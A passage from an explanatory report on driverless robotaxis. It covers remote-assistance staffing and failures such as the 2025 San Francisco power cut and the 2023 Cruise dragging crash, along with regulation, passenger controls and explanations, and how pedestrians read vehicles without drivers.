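Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 180 cars standing in that last case. The company would need at least 43 agents to keep up. The original 10 could also keep up if the company changed the software so that cars needed help every 12 minutes instead of every 2.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

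According to Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at around noon, but requests to remote staff did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. Answers then slowed, cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. Some news and city accounts counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

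The queueing example predicts this pattern of hours of normal service followed by a sudden failure. The fit is only loose, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received, how long each answer took or how many agents were working that evening. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The surge also coincided with nightfall, which may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

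More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Emergency staff who tried to get cars moved also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

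Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were also blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may tell it to go while the car in front is still blocking it.

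Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Fewer confirmations mean more driving time between requests, which in the queueing example helps more than hiring a few more agents. But these changes prepare the fleet for another power cut, and in an earthquake cars would need help with different problems. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could increase the number of agents as demand rose but gave no figures for the extra staff it had hired.

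Zoox has a more general safeguard. It monitors its remote staff's workload and reduces the number of available robotaxis if the staff are overloaded. This could work whatever causes the overload, provided that the company acts before a queue forms.

### The Cruise collision

Remote staff can also be too late when only one driverless vehicle is involved. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

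Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera on the car's left side had shown the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. A person looking at that picture might have understood at once that the car must not move, but an agent would have had little time to act. At an average of half its top speed, the car would have covered the 6 metres in about three and a half seconds, and the agent would have had to open the right view, realise what had happened and stop the car within that time. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, about three minutes after the crash the car sent Cruise's remote centre a 14-second video, which showed the impact but not the dragging.

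Requiring the car to stay still after a collision until a person has looked at the cameras could have prevented the dragging; faster staff probably would not have. But a car that waits in a live lane may be hit by another vehicle, and during a surge in requests it could wait a long time. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a crash. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person, so their safety depends on detecting anyone underneath.

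California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and its motor vehicle department accused the company of withholding the footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Too little to do, or too much

Staff who monitor vehicles continuously might notice a problem that the software has missed, but people are bad at this kind of work. Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, so some people can evidently let their attention wander and return when needed, but someone watching for a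 pedestrian under a car would have no warning that their attention was needed.

Overload also causes errors. In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked people to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance fell when people had 16 missiles, and also when they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Supporting robotaxis is a different task, so the 70 per cent figure is only a rough guide. If it did apply, the agents in the second row of the queueing example would already be making more mistakes, even though the cars' waiting times would look fine.

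Waymo's agents avoid long periods of monitoring because they wait for requests and answer them one at a time, but they know nothing about the scene when a request arrives. UDV's simulator study suggested that even drivers sitting in the car can need more than 10 seconds to grasp a situation. An agent who answers within a few seconds, from camera images alone, may well have understood only the part of the scene that the question is about. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time could discourage them from looking further.

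### What the law requires of remote staff

The EU calls this person a remote intervention operator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets the operator switch the ADS on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route and help passengers. The operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary and, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the ADS to move the vehicle at up to 6 km/h. The operator "shall not drive", so Tesla's remote driving at 10 mph would not fit this role. The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly adds rules for automated parking and leaves the definition unchanged. The EU provides for an operator only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one.

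Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every Level 4 vehicle to have a technical supervisor. This person must assess and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, switch off the automated system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers as soon as the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, far more than the driving licence and in-house training that American companies require. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

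California's rules focus more on results than on roles. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). They must also be able to clear vehicles from an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction, and the rules set training standards for remote staff (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

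Another law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it allows fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes and requires stronger operator support from 2028. An earlier version would have limited how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor. The bill requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. This requirement would not seem to affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who give assistance but do not drive.

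The United States has no federal standards for remote staff. NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to collect comments on new guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight. The comment period is due to close in July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

### Is advice a form of oversight?

A remote assistant at Waymo can only partly oversee a car, because the assistant does not observe it until it sends a request, and the ADS may reject the advice. This arrangement works best when the software is uncertain. Cruise's software misclassified the crash and acted on its mistake, so an assistant who only answers requests would not have received one.

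There are good reasons to let the ADS decline advice. The agent's pictures may be out of date, and an intruder who gained access to the link could otherwise steer cars into people. German law requires the vehicle to refuse any manoeuvre from the technical supervisor that would endanger someone, and to bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead.

But the ADS can check only what it can detect. In an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Sensors can show that a suggested path is blocked, but the doubt is particularly justified when the software needs a person to identify something it can't, because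 it then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Remote assistants can therefore influence individual cars but aren't in a position to oversee them. The power to terminate a feature or suspend a service is closer to oversight, because it doesn't depend on a request from the car and the ADS should not be allowed to reject it. Waymo's managers used that power in San Francisco, almost an hour after the requests surged.

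## What should passengers be told and allowed to do?

Remote staff also answer a robotaxi's passengers, who have nobody on board to ask. Passengers at Level 4 or 5 have no duty to drive, so the information they get doesn't have to prepare them for a takeover. But they still have a destination, may feel ill or frightened, and occasionally need to get out fast. Without a driver to respond to these needs, a robotaxi company has to decide in advance what passengers can make the car do.

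California requires companies to put these decisions in a written passenger safety plan. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) lists what the plan must cover, including hostile people inside or outside the vehicle, getting out safely, contacting the company during the ride, and access for disabled passengers. The list requires a "timely" response to passengers but sets no time limit.

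### The controls that remain

The table draws on Waymo's *In-car features* and its other help pages, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), and a Waymo statement about changing destination, quoted in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

| Control | Waymo | Zoox | What it protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Screen or app | Screen, once everyone is belted | Time to sit down and buckle up | The car waits while someone threatening approaches |
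| Change destination | App, at any time | Not described | The choice of where to go | Whoever holds the phone decides for everyone |
| Pull over | Screen or app | Screen; staff confirm by audio | A way out for someone ill or afraid | The passenger ends up somewhere dark or remote |
| Emergency stop | Not described | Not described | A way to halt a car that is driving wrongly | The car stops in front of fast traffic |
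| Call for help | Screen or app, with a 911 button in the app | Screen, overhead button, app, phone or text | Contact with a person | A slow answer, or staff watching the cabin |
| Unlock | Inside handle; staff can unlock remotely | Screen, with two manual emergency handles | Escape | Stepping into traffic, or letting an attacker in |

Passengers press a button to start the ride, but they have no button to confirm at the end that they have all their belongings. *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage* (Jacobs) describes a car at San Jose airport that left with a passenger's suitcase after he had pressed the button to open the boot. A car that waited for confirmation would avoid this, but it would block the kerb whenever someone walked off without confirming.

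The strongest control passengers have over the car's movement is a request to pull over, and the car selects where to stop. Zoox's staff speak to the riders first, which helps them identify accidental requests, such as those from a child playing with the screen, but delays the stop for someone who is about to be sick. Passengers in Waymo's cars can also ask a voice assistant to pull over. According to Android Authority, the assistant can't control the route or access live driving data, so it presumably couldn't tell a passenger why the car had just braked.

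There is a good case against an emergency stop button, since a drunk passenger could use it to stop the car on a motorway. But having the car pull over instead relies on the same software that the passenger may be worried about. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade drove through cones into a motorway work zone and sped up, while a highway patrol car followed and officers shouted for it to stop. A car that has misjudged which part of the road is open may not be good at finding a safe place to stop. Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted motorway trips.

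One compromise would be a covered button that slows the car gently in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and connects the passenger to remote support. Waymo passengers may already have a crude version. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride stops if anyone touches the steering wheel or sits in the driver's seat. Waymo tells passengers never to touch the driving controls, so this is a safeguard against interference and a poor substitute for an emergency button.

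### Help that can also end the ride

Zoox's overhead Emergency Call Button reaches company staff, not 911. The manual repeats this several times, presumably because people will assume the button calls 911. Staff can have the car pull over and can call emergency services. Waymo's 911 button also alerts its own staff. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes a newer on-screen prompt in the car for urgent help.

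The same connection lets the company monitor the cabin. Zoox's cabin camera records all the time, and staff can watch and listen live as needed. This could save a passenger who has collapsed, but it reduces everyone else's privacy, and staff can't always tell illness from sleep. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that firefighters woke a man almost an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital. At that rate, about three of those people needed hospital care, and a company that stopped calling would risk missing them. A wake-up sound before arrival, followed by a vibrating seat, might be a safer way to reduce the number of calls.

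Staff can also stop a ride against the passengers' wishes. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, Neuman (2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police when two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Few people would object to the stop, but passengers should know before they set off that staff can see inside the car and end the ride.

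### Getting out

In October 2026, a passenger in San Francisco pulled the inside handle of a Waymo at her destination, but the door didn't open. She called support, and an employee asked whether she had pulled the handle twice, then unlocked the car remotely, according to Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* (2026). She was only inconvenienced, but commenters on her video pointed out that a crash could cut the power and set the battery on fire.

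A Zoox car normally opens only its kerb-side doors, and only once it has parked somewhere safe to get out. If the screen fails, the passenger is supposed to call staff. If the passenger can't reach staff, or staff say to leave at once, the passenger pulls one of two emergency handles while pushing the door. Calling first protects passengers from stepping into traffic, but those in a smoke-filled cabin should get out without calling. Driverless cars need a manual door release that works without power or a data link, and passengers need to know where it is before an emergency.

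### When someone outside attacks the car

A robotaxi stops for people in its path, so anyone can trap its passengers by standing in front of it. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes an attack in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. They called 911 and Waymo, whose staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, the man moved far enough away for the car to leave.

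Another San Francisco passenger, Sherman Watson, was trapped for about ten minutes in May while two people smashed the windscreen. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he could not sound the horn or get staff to move the car. Waymo's app does let passengers honk the horn, but the company introduced this feature to help them find their car.

Waymo's advice in such cases includes changing the destination, which doesn't help when a person is blocking the road. The company's caution is understandable, because a remote employee who ordered the car forward could kill someone and would be acting on slightly out-of-date pictures. Reversing slowly along a clear path would be less dangerous, and using a horn, bright outside lights and a loud announcement that the police are coming even less so. Waymo says the car may use an external speaker to address bystanders.

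Some passengers have felt safe in the same situation. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and that the car's cameras reassured him. Two men harassed Amina Green in 2024, but she still preferred Waymo to drivers who had made her uncomfortable. These accounts suggest that passengers cope better if they know the doors are locked, the cameras are recording and help is coming, though they don't show whether taxis are safer with or without a driver.

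### What the car detects, what it will do and why

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a child standing between two parked vans, on a street that looks empty to its passengers. The screen could outline the child to show what the car has detected, state the next action ("Waiting, then going straight on"), or give the reason ("Waiting for a child near the road"). An outline lets passengers check that the car has detected the child, but only if they are looking at the screen and can interpret it. Stating the next action prepares them for the car to move. The reason is the most useful of the three to someone who looks up from a book and wonders why the car isn't moving. A route map, such as the one Zoox (2025) offers along with the arrival time, provides none of this information.

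*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared two of these kinds of information. Sixty-four people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Those who heard only the action drove poorly, while those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Since passengers don't drive, the reason alone looks best for them.

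The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people in a simulator an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, a chance to approve the action, or no explanation. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ, so an explanation that increases trust may not reduce anxiety.

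### The wish for control

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, studied whether people want to intervene at all. Workshop participants first designed two displays. One was minimal, like a satnav, and alerted passengers only in emergencies. The other showed everything the car was processing and planning. In an online study, 206 licensed drivers then each saw one of these displays in computer-generated pictures of two scenarios. In one scenario, another car merged dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view. After each picture, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car continue to taking over.

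People's trust in one scenario predicted their trust in the other fairly well (r = 0.58), but the amount of automation they accepted in one did not predict the amount they accepted in the other (r = −0.002). Tanevska and colleagues infer that trust is a fairly stable attitude, while the wish for control depends on the situation. That is plausible, and it supports giving passengers a way to intervene even if they seem relaxed when they get in. But the near-zero correlation may also mean that a few multiple-choice answers measured the wish for control badly.

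Tanevska and colleagues conclude that the amount of information influenced trust, but their preliminary results include no comparison between the two displays. The sentence in the paper's title came from one of only 14 people who wrote comments, and several of the others worried more about other drivers than about the car. All of them were imagining themselves in the driver's seat at Levels 0 to 3, where they could take over, whereas a robotaxi passenger who dislikes losing control can only ask the car to stop.

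### How explanations can backfire

A detailed explanation can reveal a car's perception errors to its passengers. Omeiza and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 simulator passengers specific or vague explanations. Specific ones made people feel safer when the car's perception was nearly free of errors, but raised anxiety when they exposed its mistakes. Companies should not respond by making explanations vaguer, because the anxious passengers had good reason to worry, and vague explanations that hid the errors also made people feel less safe.

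A car can also drive correctly but give a faulty explanation. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with correct or faulty explanations. The faulty explanations lowered people's opinion of the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical. An explanation produced separately from the driving decision, for instance by a language model that infers a reason from the camera image, could therefore reduce trust in a car that drives well. It could also make a bad decision sound sensible.

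People may trust an explanation that contains no information. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this with 30 people and a prototype that recommended meals. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The study was small and did not involve cars, but the message "Stopping for your safety" on a robotaxi's screen would contain just as little information.

Whether explanations overload passengers is harder to judge. Du's participants reported no extra workload from short spoken explanations, but a passenger who hears one at every junction for half an hour may well stop listening. The workshop suggests that some people want a full display and others almost nothing. The sensible default is a screen that explains only surprising events and gives more detail on request.

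### Calibrated trust

Most of these experiments count higher trust as a success, but higher trust is good only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little refuse useful help.

In a made-up example, a car handles 98 of every 100 ordinary junctions but only 60 of every 100 work zones. Researchers ask passengers how many of each they expect it to handle.

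| What passengers receive | Expected at junctions | Expected in work zones | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 19 |
| A reassuring voice | 95 | 95 | 95 | 19 |
| A display of what the car finds difficult | 95 | 65 | 80 | 4 |

The reassuring voice raises trust by 15 points without improving passengers' judgement. With the honest display, average trust stays the same, but passengers judge both situations almost correctly. The voice would therefore look better in a study that measured only average trust.

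Helldin and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in drivers. They had 59 people use a simulated automated car in snow and showed some of them the level of uncertainty about whether the car could continue driving. That group trusted the car less, but took over faster when necessary and spent more time looking away from the road.

Passengers can't take over, but how much they trust the vehicle affects other decisions, such as whether to ride, wear a seat belt or press "Pull over". *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026) describes a video of teenagers leaning out of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica. They may have trusted the car too much, or may just have been showing off. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) argues that passengers at Levels 4 and 5 may have little insight into decisions that affect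 their bodily safety and no hope of contesting them. It suggests that explanations that calibrate trust may help these passengers more than a power to intervene would. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and such explanations would have done little for Slade in the work zone.

Passengers can't judge how far to trust a car on a particular trip from overall safety figures either. Waymo estimates that its cars have 94 per cent fewer collisions causing serious injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). That is a strong reason to ride in one, but it didn't justify trusting one in motorway roadworks in May 2026. Slade drew the opposite conclusion, that the technology was "100% not ready", and had used Waymo only once more by June. He was right about the roadworks, but his experience is weak evidence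 of how the cars perform on city streets.

### Passengers with impaired sight, hearing or mobility

Finding the car may be the hard part for a blind passenger. On iPhones, Waymo offers directions to the car by sound, vibration and text, and the car can play a melody or sound its horn. The app also gives directions from the car to the final destination. Several organisations of blind people supported Waymo's 2026 expansion in California, which suggests that they expect it to make blind people more independent. Inside the car, a flat touchscreen is hard to use for someone who can't see it, so the pull-over and help buttons should have a fixed place and a shape that people can recognise by touch. The car should also announce every stop and the reason for it.

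Deaf passengers have the opposite problem, because staff mostly speak through the car's loudspeakers. Zoox confirms a pull-over request by audio, so a deaf passenger could press the button and miss the question that follows. Both companies also accept text messages, but someone in a hurry needs the question and the possible answers on the screen. Staff should also know when a passenger is deaf, so that they don't mistake silence for a medical emergency.

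Zoox passengers can bring a walker or a folding wheelchair and keep it on the floor, but there is no driver to fold or lift it, or to notice that the car has stopped beside a high kerb. Someone with weak arms or only one usable arm may be unable to work the emergency handle, which a passenger must pull while pushing the door. A passenger who can't get out alone also needs "Pull over" to stop the car at a dropped kerb, or at least a warning that there isn't one.

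### Children travelling alone

Since July 2025, teenagers aged 14 to 17 in Phoenix have been able to ride alone in Waymos using an account linked to a parent's. They can share the progress of their trip, and specially trained support staff can add a parent to a call (Waymo, 2025). In California passengers must be 18 to ride alone, but some parents send their children anyway. *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (Mass Transit, 2026) describes a mother who sent her 15-year-old daughter across San Francisco in a Waymo after dark because neither parent could drive her. Many parents consider a Waymo safer than a human driver or a newly licensed friend.

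A union of gig workers, who compete with robotaxis, filed a complaint asking the state to suspend Waymo's permit until it complies with the rules. SEIU 1021 lists the demands, including an inquiry into whether Waymo checks passengers' ages properly. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision*, proposed in September 2026, leaves the requirements for children to a later decision.

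If parents routinely break a ban on children riding alone, the ban may be worse than a permitted service with safeguards, because staff who answer a call would mistake a child on a parent's account for an adult. Children also need different controls from adults. A 14-year-old who tells the car to pull over could end up alone on an unfamiliar street, so staff should contact a parent before the doors open, unless staying inside is dangerous. Parents could reasonably follow the trip and approve a new destination, but they shouldn't be able to lock a child in.

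### A stop at night, minute by minute

Suppose a robotaxi stops in the lane of an unlit road at one in the morning, and the passenger, who is travelling alone, can see nothing ahead. The timings below are a matter of judgement, but the content follows the companies' own instructions where they exist.

The passenger needs to know within 5 seconds that the stop is deliberate and what to do. The screen and a voice could give the same short message: "The car has stopped. Stay seated with your belt on. You do not need to drive." The car should produce this message itself, without waiting for a connection. The doors stay locked from the outside, but the passenger can still open them in an emergency.

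The car should tell passengers within 30 seconds why it has stopped, even if it can only say "Something is blocking the road." If the cause is not known yet, the car should say so rather than guess. It should also show whether it has contacted staff and where the help button is, and say whether it is safer to stay or leave. Waymo tells passengers to stay in the car with their belts on after an unexpected stop. That is good advice on a quiet street, but Britain's Highway Code tells people whose cars break down on a motorway to get out and wait away from the traffic if they can do so safely. If there is smoke or fire, passengers should leave despite any instruction to stay.

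The passenger needs to know within 120 seconds what will happen next. If the car can continue, a voice message should tell the passenger before the car moves. If it can't, Waymo sends a person to drive it, and the screen shows that person's name, picture and position on a map. These details matter at night, when a stranger in a yellow vest will unlock the door from outside. Waymo promises that help will arrive "within a few minutes", and its staff can also arrange a replacement car.

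If nobody has answered after two minutes, as could easily happen during a city-wide power cut, the screen should show this. It should also show the car's exact location, in words the passenger can read out to the emergency services, and how to open the door by hand.

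## How do pedestrians and cyclists read a vehicle without a driver?

A passenger can look at a screen to find out why a robotaxi has stopped, but a pedestrian at the kerb sees an empty driver's seat and has to judge mainly from the car's movement whether it will let them cross. Researchers call it implicit communication when a movement such as braking or moving over also shows other people what the car is about to do. Explicit communication, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, sends a message without changing how the car moves.

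### Gaps, speed and distance

Someone crossing where they have no priority looks for a gap, which is the time until the next car reaches their crossing point. Crossing a 7-metre-wide road at 1.4 metres per second takes 5 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 69 metres in that time. If the car is closer than that and doesn't slow down, it will arrive before the person has reached the other side. An older person walking at 1.13 metres per second needs 6.2 seconds, during which the car covers 86 metres.

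Many people accept less. Hulse (2023) reports from earlier research, in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, that accepted gaps are rarely shorter than 2 seconds and more often at least 3. The critical gap is the time below which a person will not try to cross. Pedestrians who accept short gaps aren't necessarily reckless, because they only have to clear the lane the car is using. If that is the nearer lane and it is 3.5 metres wide, crossing it takes 2.5 seconds. According to *Wait or cross?* (2026), the gaps people accept depend on their age, luggage and companions, how long they have waited, and the size of the vehicle, among many other factors.

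People also seem to judge gaps partly by distance. In a Dutch virtual-reality experiment that Hulse describes, cars were 4 seconds away, either 11 metres away at about 10 km/h or 22 metres away at about 20 km/h. At least three-quarters of participants crossed in front of the faster car, whether it was automated or not, but most refused to cross in front of the slower automated car. Whether the car was automated made no significant difference in the full analysis. Judging by distance is dangerous on fast roads, because a car 69 metres away arrives in 5 seconds at 50 km/h but in 3.1 seconds at 80 km/h.

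### Braking as a message

A car can make a short gap safe to cross by slowing down, but the pedestrian has to notice that it is slowing. Gustav Markkula, a researcher at the University of Leeds, says in the IET article *Psychological model could make driverless cars more human friendly* that pedestrians seem to add up evidence from the car's distance, speed, braking and headlight flashes before deciding whether to cross.

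Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, tested whether the timing of braking matters. Thirty people stood beside a virtual one-lane road in a room-sized simulator, and a driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from 3 or 6 seconds away. The car either braked gently from the start, held its speed and then braked harder, or didn't brake at all. When it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. In 1,080 trials, people either walked across or let the car pass. They then watched clips of the same approaches and said whether the car was stopping for them.

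People crossed earlier when the car braked early, and were better at recognising that it was giving way. One pair of trials, in which both cars started 67 metres away at 40 km/h, shows why. After 3.4 seconds, the car that braked early was 34 metres away and had slowed to 28 km/h, while the other was 29 metres away and still travelling at 40 km/h. The early-braking car took longer to stop, about 11.6 seconds compared with 8.1, but a car that brakes early may not have to stop at all if the pedestrian crosses sooner.

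Pedestrians can't read a speedometer, but they can see how fast the car's image grows. If θ is the angle that the car takes up in the pedestrian's view, then

τ = θ / (rate at which θ grows) ≈ distance / speed

which is roughly the time to collision. At constant speed, τ falls by one second every second. If the car is braking at a constant rate a, just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, its distance is v²/2a, so τ equals v/2a. The speed v falls by a every second, so τ falls by only half a second per second. A pedestrian who sees τ falling more slowly than that is looking at a car that will stop in time. Late in an approach this is easy to see, but early on the image grows so slowly that gentle braking is hard to tell from none.

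Tian and colleagues also found that people tended to make the dangerous mistake of assuming that a slow car was giving way, whether or not it was braking. A robotaxi driving cautiously past a row of shops at a steady 25 km/h could therefore seem to be letting people cross.

Most people wait for stronger evidence than gentle braking if they can. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), more than 90 per cent of those who crossed in front of a yielding car did so only when it had stopped or nearly stopped. The car always stopped 4 metres away, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping further back would have persuaded people sooner. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists stopping distance among the documented influences on whether people cross in front of a yielding car. Stopping well short leaves more room for error, but if the car stops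 too far back, people may think it has stopped for something else.

Cars can also signal by moving sideways. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* describes a study using linked simulators, where one person drove and another walked. Drivers moved towards the pedestrian when they were yielding and away when they were not, since a driver who means to stop has no need to steer round anyone. Very small signals may fail. In another simulator study in the same review, automated cars slowed briefly to show their intention to drivers who were thinking of overtaking, but the drivers behaved no differently, possibly because they did not notice.

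### How much do eye contact and gestures matter?

American road safety agencies advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing, which suggests that pedestrians lose something important when the driver's seat is empty. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021), observers in Leeds, Munich and Athens recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites, all on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h. Nobody honked, and two drivers flashed their headlights. About 4 per cent of drivers and 6 per cent of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89 per cent of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

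These figures exclude eye contact, which the observers dropped after a pilot because they couldn't be certain when it had happened. Instead, Lee and colleagues questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Twenty-seven per cent said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross, and the same share said the driver had returned it. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

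Other research gives eye contact a larger role. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians seek it to check that a driver has seen them or to request priority, and may feel safer as a result. Lee and Domeyer describe recordings of American traffic in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60 per cent of encounters. Those cues included movement and gaze as well as waving, so the figure doesn't contradict the rarity of gestures in Europe. Gestures are also more common where traffic is slow. Hulse reports that pedestrians gestured in 17 per cent of encounters in a station car park in Leeds.

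Distance probably explains much of the disagreement. Pedestrians can hardly make out a face behind a windscreen 69 metres away, so they have to decide whether to use a gap in 50 km/h traffic from the car's movement. A glance helps when the car is close and slow and neither side is sure who should go first. A driverless car is therefore likely to cause more confusion in car parks and narrow streets than on ordinary urban roads.

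### Ghost drivers

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested how pedestrians and cyclists respond to a car that seems to have no driver. They dressed a driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat, with see-through fabric over the face and openings for the arms. The car had sensors on the roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". It met pedestrians at a car park exit on Stanford's campus, where they had priority, and cyclists at a roundabout.

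The cameras recorded 67 people, 18 of them at the roundabout. Of the 30 who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 believed the car was driving itself. Most people crossed in the usual way. Only two clearly avoided the front of the car by walking round it, both on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped late and then briefly started again just as people were about to cross. Several others hesitated or searched the car for a driver. One said they had begun to cross but stopped to wait when they saw the car start to move.

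Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with lights or a robotic face. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it had no ordinary car for comparison and took place on a Silicon Valley campus, where people may be unusually relaxed about new technology. It better supports the narrower conclusion that people can cope without a driver's face as long as the car moves predictably.

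Researchers have since repeated the method in Europe. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) included a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, who did behave differently around the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, while the reverse was true for a normal car.

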